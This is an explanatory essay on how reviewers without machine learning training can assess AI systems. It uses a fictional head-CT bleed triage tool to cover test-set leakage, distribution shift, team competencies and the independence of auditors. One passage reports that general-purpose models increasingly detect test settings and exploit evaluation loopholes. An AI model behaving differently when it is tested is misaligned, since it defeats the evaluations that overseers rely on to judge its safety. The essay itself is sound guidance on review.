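# How non-specialist reviewers can assess machine learning systems they did not build

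## Who reviews machine learning systems and what they are asked to judge

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. The developer (the organisation building the system) collects examples of the task, and a computer adjusts a large mathematical function until its outputs match them. Hospitals, banks and aircraft makers buy or build such systems, and the same basic method produces the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots and software agents. Before a system goes into use, and often afterwards, a reviewer who had no part in building it usually has to judge whether it is safe enough or works well enough. Many reviewers trained as engineers, doctors, lawyers or auditors and have no background in machine learning. Most of the evidence they see comes from the developer, which wants the system approved.

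### A fictional scan tool

Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that processes CT scans of the head, which emergency departments order after a fall or a suspected stroke. When the output points to a possible bleed in or around the brain, the software moves that scan to the top of the radiologist's reading list. The radiologist still reads every scan and the tool makes no diagnosis, so its only benefit is that the scans it correctly flags are read sooner. The harms are mostly delays. If the tool misses a bleed, that scan may be read later than it would have been without the tool, because other scans have moved ahead of it. Every false alarm also delays the reading of other patients' scans. Radiologists may also come to treat an unflagged scan as a clean one.

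The company and its tool are invented, but tools of this type exist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database *Product Classification* has an entry for software that prioritises time-sensitive scans for named clinical users and gives them no other information from the image. The makers of such tools state the tools' limits in some detail. Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA records, lists the limits of one brain-bleed tool, Brainomix 360 Triage ICH. Its maker validated it only on GE and Philips scanners. The tool is not for detecting bleeds confined to the space around the brain or for patients who had brain surgery in the previous six weeks, and scans that show tumours, shunts or blurring from movement are unsuitable. According to the record for a second tool, also on Innolitics, it should not be used to rule out a bleed.

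### Three reviewers and their decisions

A regulator's examiner works for a public authority and decides whether to permit a product. A company that wanted to sell the scan tool in the United States would first file with the FDA, where an examiner would clear or reject it. Examiners have legal powers but can find technical skill harder to get, and four British regulators have begun to pool theirs in a group on auditing AI systems. According to their joint forum, DRCF (2026), the group spent its March session on formal information-gathering powers, including how to make requests to firms so that the answers are useful.

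CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from a British government advisory body, describes certification as an independent body's attestation, after testing, that a product, service, organisation or individual meets objective standards. The certifier does not judge whether those standards are strict enough. A certificate does not by itself give permission to sell a product, but the law can make it a condition of sale. The EU does this for many medical devices, which a notified body (an organisation that a member state designates for the purpose) must assess before they reach the market.

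Internal reviewers belong to the developer or the buyer and decide whether to release a system, buy it or stop. They include internal auditors, hospital purchasing committees and the board committee that signs off a launch. Banks have whole departments for this work, and CDEI calls model risk management a crucial in-house function in finance. General-purpose AI has also relied heavily on internal reviewers. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to turn parts of it into law.

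These three reviewers would read the same file on the scan tool for different purposes. The examiner wants to know whether the tool is fit for sale to hospitals in general. The certifier wants to know whether the file satisfies each clause of the standard. A hospital's purchasing committee needs to know whether the tool will help its own patients on its own scanners, which the other two may not have checked.

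### How a developer makes and tests a model

To build the scan tool, the developer gathers a large collection of old head scans, and radiologists label each one "bleed" or "no bleed". These labelled scans are the training data. The model is the function that turns a scan into an output. To a computer a scan is a long list of numbers, $x$, recording the brightness at each point. The model $f$ combines them with a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights $\theta$, and produces a score between 0 and 1. Training is the search for weights that make the scores fit the labels:

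$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of scans, $y_i$ is the label of scan $i$ (1 for a bleed, 0 for none), and $L$ is a loss that grows as the score moves away from the label. The computer starts from arbitrary weights, then repeatedly calculates the loss and shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. The developer then picks a threshold, and the software flags every scan that scores above it.

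This procedure does not require the weights to correspond to anything a radiologist would recognise. If most of the bleeds in the training data came from one trauma centre whose scanner left a faint pattern in its images, weights that respond to that pattern would also reduce the training error.

A low cost on the training data therefore proves little, since the weights may simply fit the peculiarities of those particular scans. So the developer keeps some labelled scans out of training and measures the finished model on them. These are the test set. The separation has to be real. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, whose 2024 concept paper on machine learning has unusually careful definitions, treats two data sets as independent only when they share no data and have a certain level of statistical independence as well. Two scans of the same patient, one in training and one in the test set,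 would be different files and would still spoil the test. (Developers usually hold back a further "validation" set for choosing between versions of a model. In medicine "validation" often means the final test, so it is worth asking which one a document is about.)

A model generalises if it does well on cases that were not in its training data. EASA adds the qualification that these cases must come from the same distribution as the training data, meaning the same mix of patients, machines and conditions, in the same proportions. A good test result applies in use only to the extent that the conditions of use resemble those of the test. So a developer should declare an operating domain, the range of conditions and inputs within which its claims are meant to hold. For the scan tool, that might be adults with no recent brain surgery, scanned on certain makes of scanner.

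Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data the developer built or tested it on. If the hospital replaces a scanner or starts taking patients from a new stroke service, the test result is no longer a reliable guide to the tool's performance. Some shifts take the system visibly outside its declared domain, but others are harder to catch. EASA uses "novelty" for a case that satisfies every listed condition but still does not belong, because the list lacked a condition that mattered. For example, a hospital could change the software that builds the image from the raw X-ray readings, while every patient was still an adult scanned on an approved make of scanner.

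It also matters whether the model keeps changing in use. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" systems, which are fixed before they enter service, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt in use. The scan tool would count as a learned system. Under the roadmap, the developer of a learned system must assure each new version before release. Nobody can qualify every version of a learning system, so the assurance has to cover the learning itself, and the agency regards that as a research topic.

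General-purpose models are harder to assess this way. They perform such a wide variety of tasks that they have no clear operating domain to declare, and no single test set resembles their use. Bengio and colleagues report a worse problem for reviewers: it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A reviewer can at least treat the scan tool's outputs on test scans as a sample of what it would do with similar patients, but cannot assume the same of a model whose behaviour depends on whether it is being tested.

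### Why reading the code does not settle it

A reviewer can partly assess conventional software by reading its code. If an alarm must sound below a certain altitude, some lines of code should compare the altitude with that limit and sound the alarm. Large programs still surprise people who have read the code, but a reviewer can trace the requirements to the code that implements them, and aviation regulators have long required developers to show this link.

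Machine learning systems lack that link. The FAA gives the example of a neural network with thousands of weights, each used in basic arithmetic, none of which anyone can trace to a higher-level requirement. The usual failure analysis is also harder. Engineers list the ways each part could go wrong and trace the consequences upward, but they may not be able to identify a learned model's anomalous behaviour in advance. To address this, the agency suggests extensive stress testing, first of the component and then of the system and the whole aircraft.

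The code that does exist is short and generic. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Karpathy, is a single 200-line file that trains and runs a small GPT-type language model. He says it contains the full algorithm and that everything else is for efficiency. A programmer could read it in an afternoon but would learn nothing about what a particular model built with it will write, because that depends on the documents the model was trained on. The same is true of the scan tool. If the "bleed" and "no bleed" labels were swapped and the model retrained, the same code would flag the healthy patients. EASA (2026) told a conference of civil aviation authorities that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

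Code review is still useful because ordinary software surrounds the model. That software fetches the scan, puts the images in order and updates the reading list, and a mistake in it can hurt a patient just as a bad model can. If the program drops the last image of every scan, for example, a competent programmer can find the error by reading the code.

### Product, process and organisation

Reviewers may have to judge a machine learning system, the process the developer used to build it, or the organization that built it. People often confuse these three, particularly when a certificate is involved.

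The FDA mainly reviews triage software as a product. The US rule for these tools, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, requires details of the test methods, the characteristics of the data set and the accuracy of the algorithm, along with evidence that prioritised scans reach a clinician sooner. Results must include their statistical uncertainty and separate analyses by factors such as lesion type, disease stage and imaging equipment.

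EASA's "learning assurance" is an example of process review. It consists of planned and systematic steps to show that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. For the scan tool, a reviewer would ask how the developer chose the scans, who labelled them, what happened when two radiologists disagreed, and how the developer kept the test set separate.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage their AI work. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says that such management standards focus on organisational practices, whereas the EU's AI Act targets individual systems.

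A company could be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 and still sell a poor scan tool. IAF and ISO, the bodies behind this kind of certification, addressed the general point in a joint statement on ISO 9001, the best-known quality management standard. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* explains that the standard sets requirements for an organisation's management system, not its products, and that certification does not imply that anyone has certified the product. They presumably included this explanation because customers kept reading the certificate as a product certification. The two bodies have since replaced the statement with a broader one on management systems.

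A sound process is better evidence about the product, but it is still indirect. The developer may do everything properly with scans from two university hospitals and still produce a model that does badly in a rural clinic.

A good result in a product test does not show that the developer will notice when performance slips, or take the same care over the next version. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make this argument about the companies with the most capable general-purpose models. They use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about overall risk from one component examined in isolation. Harm can come from a model that the company uses only internally, or from one that somebody steals, and no test of the public product would reveal either risk. They add that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies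 keep changing their systems. That concern seems right for a chatbot whose developer updates it constantly, but less pressing for a scan tool that stays fixed between approved versions.

### The developer knows more and wants approval

In each of these cases, the developer made the claim, understands it better than the reviewer does, and gains if the reviewer accepts it. CDEI reports that people who need to rely on a system often lack the information or specialist knowledge to check what others say about it, and that commercial incentives work against reliable assurance. A firm can commission checks only on what affects its reputation. Brundage and colleagues observe that even when AI developers let outsiders examine their systems, the developers can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what gets published, and that public information rarely shows whether someone softened or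 withheld a bad result.

The scan tool's developer can make the tool look better than it is without being dishonest. The developer has to choose which hospitals supply the test scans, which unreadable scans to leave out and where to set the threshold. Each choice can be defensible even if together they make the results too favorable. The reviewer still needs the developer, because nobody else has the records. The FAA points out that aviation regulation also relies on the designer to take responsibility for the design and provide assurance that it is acceptable.

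Developers cannot read a model's weights much better than anyone else can, and EASA lists limits to human comprehension among the main challenges of the technology. Their advantage is that they know where the data came from, which tests they ran, and which results they left out. A reviewer with no machine learning training can ask for all of this information and understand a good part of the answer.

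It helps to sort the questions by what they take to answer. For the scan tool, some of them would be:

| Question | What the answer mainly takes |
|---|---|
| Could information from the test scans have leaked into training? | Machine learning knowledge, and the data records |
| Is the model responding to the bleed, or to some mark of the hospital the scan came from? | Machine learning knowledge |
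| Did the test include enough bleeds to support the stated accuracy? | Statistics |
| Which bleeds are dangerous to leave waiting, and for how long? | Knowledge of emergency medicine and radiology |
| Do results from adults in two hospitals support a claim about all patients? | Logic |
| Did the developer run other tests and leave them out of the file? | Access |

Only the top two rows call for a machine learning specialist. They matter because a leak between training and test data can make the reported accuracy worthless, and a reviewer who has never heard of the problem will not think to check for it. But a specialist working alone would be poorly placed to judge the other four. EASA advises aviation authorities to set up a group that covers safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors, and to decide early what documents, test evidence and audit access they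 need.

Specialists have to do more of the review when a model is general-purpose. Only people who have run tests for dangerous abilities can judge whether the testers tried hard enough to draw one out, or whether the model behaved differently because it was being tested. A careful outsider can still check whether the company's conclusion follows from the results it reports.

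## Deciding what the review team must know

The scan tool raised six questions, and only two needed a machine learning specialist. Before the developer's file arrives, someone has to decide who will answer each question and how much that person needs to know. Four published frameworks can help, though each is meant for different people.

*The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* is for regulators that want to rate their own organisation. The Department for Business and Trade's *Core Regulatory Skills Framework* (2026) covers individual officials at British regulators. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies to the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for AI Assurance / AI Governance Role Archetypes*, from the digital skills framework SFIA, profiles the people who build, govern and audit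 AI.

| Framework | Whom it covers | What it asks about AI | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* | A regulator as a whole | Capability at each stage of regulation | The regulator itself |
| Department for Business and Trade framework | Individual officials | At entry level, recognising an emerging technology and passing it to a specialist | The official or the employer |
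| ISO/IEC 42006 | Auditors of AI management systems | Basic AI knowledge from every auditor, machine learning knowledge from the team | The certification body, then whoever accredits it |
| SFIA profiles | Digital roles in any organisation | From independent auditors, the ability to question technical evidence | The employer |

### What the frameworks demand

The capability tool has three optional levels of assessment: a short summary for managers and two more detailed versions that go through the regulator's work by stage and by activity. A regulator might learn that it can write guidance on AI but has nobody to inspect an AI product. Because the result describes the whole organisation, a regulator could rate itself highly even if the examiner who receives the scan tool's file doesn't know what a test set is.

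The British skills framework is voluntary and covers 20 skills. It has four levels, with the top one split into "advanced practitioner" and "leader". For emerging technologies, officials at the "working" level follow checklists and flag cases for specialist input. Practitioners assess what the technology means for their regulator and consult specialists. Higher levels mostly involve planning and policy. No level requires an official to examine a model, because the department expects regulators to add their own specialist frameworks. The framework therefore works only if a specialist is available to take the case. Working-level staff should also be able to identify and report gaps and biases in a data set, which would help directly with the scan tool.

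SFIA uses "skills" for what a role is responsible for doing and "literacy" for what someone must understand to do it credibly, a distinction the other frameworks mostly leave implicit. An independent AI auditor does not design or run AI systems, so the role requires literacy rather than skill in building them. The auditor should be able to trace data and models from start to finish, know the realistic ways AI fails, and question the evidence critically. The profiles place this work at levels 4 to 6 of SFIA's seven levels of responsibility. At level 4 the auditor tests evidence under direction, at level 5 leads the audit and exercises professional judgement, and at level 6 decides what the organisation audits and challenges its senior managers. SFIA only describes these roles, so an employer still has to find out whether a given person fits one.

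ISO/IEC 42006 is the strictest of the four. Each auditor needs a university education or its equivalent, at least four years in a full-time information technology or data protection job, and at least one year of work with AI. Auditors must also complete at least 24 hours of training and have done ten days of other management-system audits, or three such audits, in the past five years. An experienced hospital radiologist would not meet the job requirement and could join the audit only as a technical expert. The certification body may bring in individual outside experts, but it may not outsource the audit.

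A non-specialist with general knowledge can make the final certification decision, provided that a different employee with full technical competence reviews the audit report first. This arrangement would suit many boards and committees.

The standard is of limited use to anyone reviewing a product, because its auditors examine how a company manages AI and it does not require them to be able to test a model. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products. A hospital could reasonably borrow the standard's structure for its own review team, but hiring an auditor who meets the standard would not give the team all the knowledge it needs.

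### The rules in EU law

Article 31 of the EU's AI Act requires a notified body to have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff available at all times, with experience of the relevant types of AI system and data. The body may use subcontractors, but its own staff must be competent enough to evaluate the subcontractors' work. Unlike ISO/IEC 42006, the article sets no minimum years of experience or hours of training, so the national authority that designates the body has to judge whether its staff are good enough.

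Under Annex VII of the Act, those staff examine the developer's technical documentation and can obtain access to the training and test data. If the developer's tests do not satisfy them, they must carry out adequate tests themselves. In limited cases they can also ask for access to the model. A notified body therefore needs staff who can test a system as well as read reports about it.

Article 31 has applied since August 2025, but the duties of most developers whose systems need assessment start well after that. The Act originally set them to start in August 2026 for many high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A buyer who wants to rely on an assessment under the Act should check which date applies to that type of product.

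The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies sign voluntarily, commits developers of the most capable models to using independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a company has searched and found nobody qualified. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and good information security. This is much deeper technical knowledge than the British framework requires, which makes sense because an evaluator who is looking for help with biological weapons in a model's answers must recognise it on sight.

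### Training everyone or sharing the skills

An organisation with no machine learning staff could train all its reviewers in the subject or assemble a team whose members cover the necessary skills between them. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, provides the best direct evidence on this choice. It is based on interviews with 15 people who worked in or knew about AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and the organisations behind them. The interviewees named technical knowledge, law and policy, and risk management as the essential areas. They thought one person was unlikely to have deep expertise in all of them, and preferred a team of specialists to a group of generalists with a little of each.

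One of their reasons is that a team often cannot tell at the start what expertise the review will require. The scan tool's file might show that the company changed its labelling rules halfway through, and the team would then need a radiologist to say whether the old and new labels mean the same thing. If the members had all taken the same machine learning course, none of them could answer that question.

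Fifteen interviews can show what practitioners believe, but not that specialist teams find more errors. Some of the interviewees also sell assurance services and would benefit from a recommendation to hire several specialists. The study also reports that firms may not be able to afford so many people, and that specialists from different fields do not automatically work well together. For instance, a lawyer may understand what a legal rule forbids, while the data scientist who has to measure it does not. Groves and colleagues treat the ability to translate between disciplines as a separate competency.

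There is also a good argument for giving everyone at least a little training. If only one member understands machine learning, nobody else can tell when that member is wrong. The others may also fail to mention facts that matter. The manager of a hospital's imaging systems may know that the scanners received new image-processing software last spring, but will not think to mention it without having heard of distribution shift.

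ISO/IEC 42006 combines the two approaches. Every auditor must know the general concepts and terms of AI and the stages in the life of an AI system. The team must also know about machine learning methods and algorithms, data quality, and bias, but this knowledge can be divided among its members. The team's combined knowledge must also suit the client's technical area. An auditor whose year of AI experience was in language processing could help audit the scan tool's maker, but someone on the team would have to know about image recognition.

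A little notation makes the difference between these requirements clear. Score each team member $j$ from 0 to 3 on each skill $i$, and call that score $s_{ij}$. If everyone needs some knowledge of the skill, the weakest member must reach a minimum $f_i$. If the team also needs one person who can do the work, the strongest member must reach a higher standard $r_i$:

$$\min_j s_{ij} \ge f_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_j s_{ij} \ge r_i$$

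Suppose a reviewer needs a score of 3 to find a leak between training and test data, and a score of 1 to follow an explanation of one. A team of four people who each score 1 has the same average as a team with scores of 0, 0, 1 and 3. Everyone on the first team would understand a leak if somebody pointed it out, but none of them would find one. The second team has one person who could find it, but two colleagues would be unable to follow the explanation. For most reviews of narrow systems, a better target is a team with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 3, because one member can find a leak and the rest can follow the explanation. This requires some basic training for three people and the time of one specialist, whom the organisation can hire for the review.

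### How long a list of skills stays useful

Any such list can go out of date. Groves and colleagues warn that competencies that work today may be inadequate for new systems, especially when new capabilities bring new risks. Methods for checking conventional predictive models are reasonably well established. For generative models, which produce text or images, an assessor must also know how to design test prompts, because a different spelling or a synonym can noticeably alter the answer. One interviewee described the methods for evaluating more autonomous systems as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

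The same study still recommends that the field define its competencies, arguing that assurance will struggle to become a coherent profession without some agreement on what practitioners should know and do. More practically, a hospital hiring an assessor needs some way to compare candidates, and it cannot complain that an assessor lacked a skill nobody had said was necessary.

To limit the problems caused by skill lists going out of date, Groves and colleagues propose separating general competencies from specialised ones and certifying people in modular "tracks". An assessor could then keep a qualification in risk management while replacing an outdated module on testing. ISO/IEC 42006 relies on continuing education, requiring auditors to keep their knowledge of AI current. Describing a skill by its result also helps, because "can establish whether two data sets share patients" will stay useful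 longer than the name of the software currently used to do it.

The danger is smaller for the scan tool than for a chatbot. In three years, reviewers of a fixed model that sorts head scans will face much the same questions and need much the same training to answer them.

### The British plan for a profession

Britain has done more than most countries to try to make AI assurance a recognised profession. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported that the market had more than 524 companies, employing about 12,500 people. Yet the government concluded that it was unclear what combination of skills those people needed. Certifications existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

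The government and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that every AI auditor needs to know about risks and how to reduce them, legal and ethical compliance, and the sector they are auditing. Auditors who examine governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who assess the technology need a deeper understanding of complex AI systems. Firms mostly trained their own staff, because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. "There's no university course for this," said a practitioner in *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, an article from ICAEW, the accountants' professional body.

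In its roadmap, the government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the methods that firms use, and accrediting firms. It judged the market too immature for the last two to deliver their full benefits, so it chose to begin with individuals. But it thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately.

In June 2026 it launched a consortium to do the groundwork. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads the group, whose members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute. BCS says the group is due to produce a skills and competencies framework, a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering practitioners within its initial one-year term.

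The framework had not appeared by the end of September. techUK's *One year on* announced an event on 28 September with sessions to test the "emerging" framework against practitioners' experience. It also listed the lack of an agreed competency framework among the sector's problems. The trade association leads the consortium's industry advisory group, so it was in a position to know. Two days after the event, the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, released its own framework. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* introduces it as a guide to the roles, skills and knowledge of people who govern AI within organisations, from executives to specialists. Reviewers in Britain can now choose between several lists, but the government-backed one has not been published yet.

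Nobody seems to have shown that following any of these frameworks makes reviews better. Showing this would require comparing teams that meet a framework with teams that do not, using the same files, and no such study appears to exist. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive evidence about which assurance activities work and under what conditions, but argue that organisations should use them anyway and adjust as evidence accumulates. The following spring, Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reported that the institute had again found limited evidence for current approaches, many of which still depended on self-assessment and voluntary disclosure.

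Some of the requirements, such as basic knowledge of AI for every auditor, are easy to defend without testing them. It is much harder to justify requiring four years in information technology rather than two, or to explain why 24 hours of training is enough. Organisations that adopt those numbers should treat them as sensible guesses.

### A skills matrix for the scan tool

Suppose a hospital considering the scan tool appoints four people to review it. The lead reviewer comes from the quality and safety office. The others are a radiologist who reads emergency scans, a medical statistician, and the manager of the imaging systems. None of them has built a machine learning model. In the matrix below, "does" means the person can carry out the task, and "follows" means the person can understand someone else's answer and question it.

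| The team must be able to | Lead | Radiologist | Statistician | Imaging manager | Can the hospital buy it in? | If nobody can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain training data, test set, threshold and operating domain | Does | Does | Does | Does | No | Train the team first |
| Establish that no patient's scans are in both the training data and the test set | Follows | – | Follows | Follows | Yes, from a machine learning specialist | **Stop the review** |
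| Find out whether the model responds to the bleed or to some mark of the scanner | Follows | Follows | – | Follows | Yes, from the same specialist | Wait for the specialist |
| Calculate the uncertainty in the share of bleeds missed | Follows | – | Does | – | Yes | Hire a statistician |
| Judge which bleeds are dangerous to leave waiting | Follows | Does | – | – | Yes, from another hospital | Ask another hospital |
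| Compare the hospital's patients and scanners with those in the test | Follows | Does | Follows | Does | No | Involve staff who know them |
| Check that every image reaches the tool and every flag reaches the reading list | – | Follows | – | Does | Yes | Delay installation |
| Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, and refuse if it does not | Does | Follows | Follows | Follows | No | Replace the lead |

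The hospital has to buy in two of the eight skills, and one specialist can supply both. It should not buy in the skill in the last row. A consultant can advise the lead reviewer, but the hospital is responsible for its patients and needs someone on its own staff who can understand the reasons for a refusal and defend it to colleagues who want the tool.

The missing skill in the second row is the strongest reason to stop the review, because the team might never notice the gap. Without a radiologist, the team would soon realise that it could not say which bleeds were urgent, but if nobody can check for shared patients, the file will still look complete and the accuracy may look excellent. The hospital could avoid the problem by running the tool on its own past scans, provided the company had never had them, but it would need people to run this new test.

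A specialist also needs the records that show which patients went into which data set. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certification body asks the client before an audit what information it will withhold, then decides whether an adequate audit is possible without that information. If not, the audit cannot take place until the client arranges access. The hospital can ask the company the same question before paying for a specialist.

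The review team should also check the entries in the matrix, since a job title does not prove that a person can do the task. A short exercise is enough. The lead could tell the statistician that a tool flagged 92 of 100 bleeds and ask what share it would catch in future patients. A good answer would include a range, roughly 85% to 96%, and a warning that the range applies only to similar patients. To test the basic knowledge in the first row, the lead could ask each member whether it matters that one scan of a patient is in the training data and another is in the test data. Anyone who says no needs more training before the review starts.

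The matrix would need new rows for a general-purpose product. If the hospital later considered a chatbot that drafts discharge letters, it would still need a clinician to judge the errors and a lead who can refuse the product. It would also need someone who can write realistic test prompts, vary their wording and check whether the drafts change in ways that could harm a patient. None of the four people on the scan tool team can do this, and the specialist they hired to look for leaked scans may not be able to either.

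## Keeping the review independent of the developer

The hospital now has people who can review the scan tool, but they also have to be free to reject it. Capture happens when a reviewer comes to serve the interests of the party under review, or to adopt its views. It can happen without bribery or bad faith, because an honest reviewer who hears only the developer's account for six months may end up believing it.

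### Four routes to capture

Payment is the most obvious way a developer can influence a reviewer. If the developer chooses and pays the reviewer, the reviewer knows that the developer may not hire it again after a harsh report. Makers of medical devices in the EU choose and pay the notified body that assesses them, and one such body certified a company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

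A developer can pay a reviewer in kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, takes no money from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which those companies sell the use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that tokens worth millions of dollars compromise METR's independence much as cash would. That seems too strong for tokens that METR uses up in testing, which are more like a car that a manufacturer gives to a laboratory for crash tests. But METR would find it hard to do the work without free tokens, and the companies can stop supplying them.

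Reviewers also depend on the developer for data and explanations. METR (2026) acknowledged this in its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, together with background from its earlier work. METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests itself. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text.

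Reviewers without machine learning knowledge are most exposed to this second route. They can turn down a job offer or declare a friendship as easily as a specialist can, but they cannot easily tell whether a technical explanation is sound. Suppose the scan tool's file shows that it flagged 92 of 100 bleeds, with a footnote that the company left out ten more because the scans were unreadable. The company's engineer explains that this is normal practice, which may be true. A specialist would still ask for the result with those scans included. If the tool had caught only four of those ten bleeds, the share it caught would fall from 92% to 87%. A reviewer who learned what "normal practice" means from the company is unlikely to ask for that result.

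Shared outlook and social ties weaken a reviewer's independence more slowly. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges concludes that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. The essay is a polemic, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic more than once, but the concern is reasonable. A reviewer may soften a criticism for a friend. People with the same training may also agree, without discussing it, that some questions are not worth asking. A radiologist who trained alongside the scan company's medical adviser might share the adviser's view that very small bleeds can wait, and so never ask how many of them the tool misses.

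Career prospects can influence a reviewer who has no current tie to the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, asks in its independence standard, AEF-1, whether any evaluator simultaneously works for the company under evaluation or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this question misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. Bak-Coleman cites a METR assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The correct answer on the form was still "No", but METR disclosed the talks anyway. Scientific journals usually ask about a longer period. PNAS, for example, asks for competing interests from the previous 48 months.

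None of this proves that the evaluator went easy on Anthropic. Someone hoping for a job there might even try to impress the company with a tough report. But readers cannot tell which happened, so they have to discount the work either way.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that changing a reviewer's incentives changes the review comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. The state requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

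They left about half the plants, chosen at random, under the old system, in which each plant picked and paid its own auditor. For the others they made several changes together:

- The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not bargain over it or withhold it.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
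- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks more closely earned more.

The researchers also took their own measurements at plants under the old system to check the auditors' reports. The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when 59% did. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit.

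Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The improvement also appeared among audit firms that worked under both systems at once. Their honesty varied with who had hired them, so the new system cannot simply have attracted more honest firms.

The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much readings usually vary between plants. Duflo and colleagues used it because different pollutants are measured in different units. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator could impose heavy penalties on extreme polluters.

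Two features of the experiment limit what AI reviewers can learn from it. Each plant under the new system got the whole package, so the effect of random assignment can't be separated from the effects of the fees and the back-checks. The auditors also already knew how to measure pollution. They could take a reading from a chimney without asking the factory for anything, so they could be accurate once they had a reason to be honest. An AI reviewer, even with perfect incentives, may have nothing to examine except the developer's file.

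Pooled fees would transfer most easily because they do not depend on what the reviewer is measuring. Random assignment would work for products like the scan tool if enough qualified bodies existed, but there are so few evaluators for the most capable general-purpose models that a random draw might pick the same group every year.

Back-checks suit some parts of AI review very well. A fixed model gives a second team the same thing to measure, whereas a chimney may be cleaner on the day of the second visit. If a reviewer reports that the scan tool flagged 92 of 100 bleeds, another team can run the same version on the same scans and count. The deterrent can be strong even when checks are rare. If a second team repeats each result with probability $q$, the chance that it repeats at least one of $n$ false results is

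$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a second team checks one in five of the reviewer's results and five of the results are false, the chance that it catches at least one false result is 67%. This calculation assumes that the team picks each result independently and that the reviewer cannot predict which ones it will pick. It also applies only to results that somebody can repeat. A second team could disagree with the judgement that a model poses little risk of catastrophe, but it could not show that the judgement was false by repeating a measurement.

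### Auditors that AI companies hire themselves

Under the main American arrangement for general-purpose AI, companies hire their own auditors, a practice the Gujarat experiment removed. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House that set out four commitments without dates. The dates followed in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

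Each company picks its own auditor. The auditor has no deadline, so a board committee could meet in January to review compliance before the auditor has found anything. The commitment to hold that meeting is also worded more softly than the rest, since the companies only "aim" to hold it. Board members who attend should ask the auditor directly what it has examined so far and what it has requested but not received.

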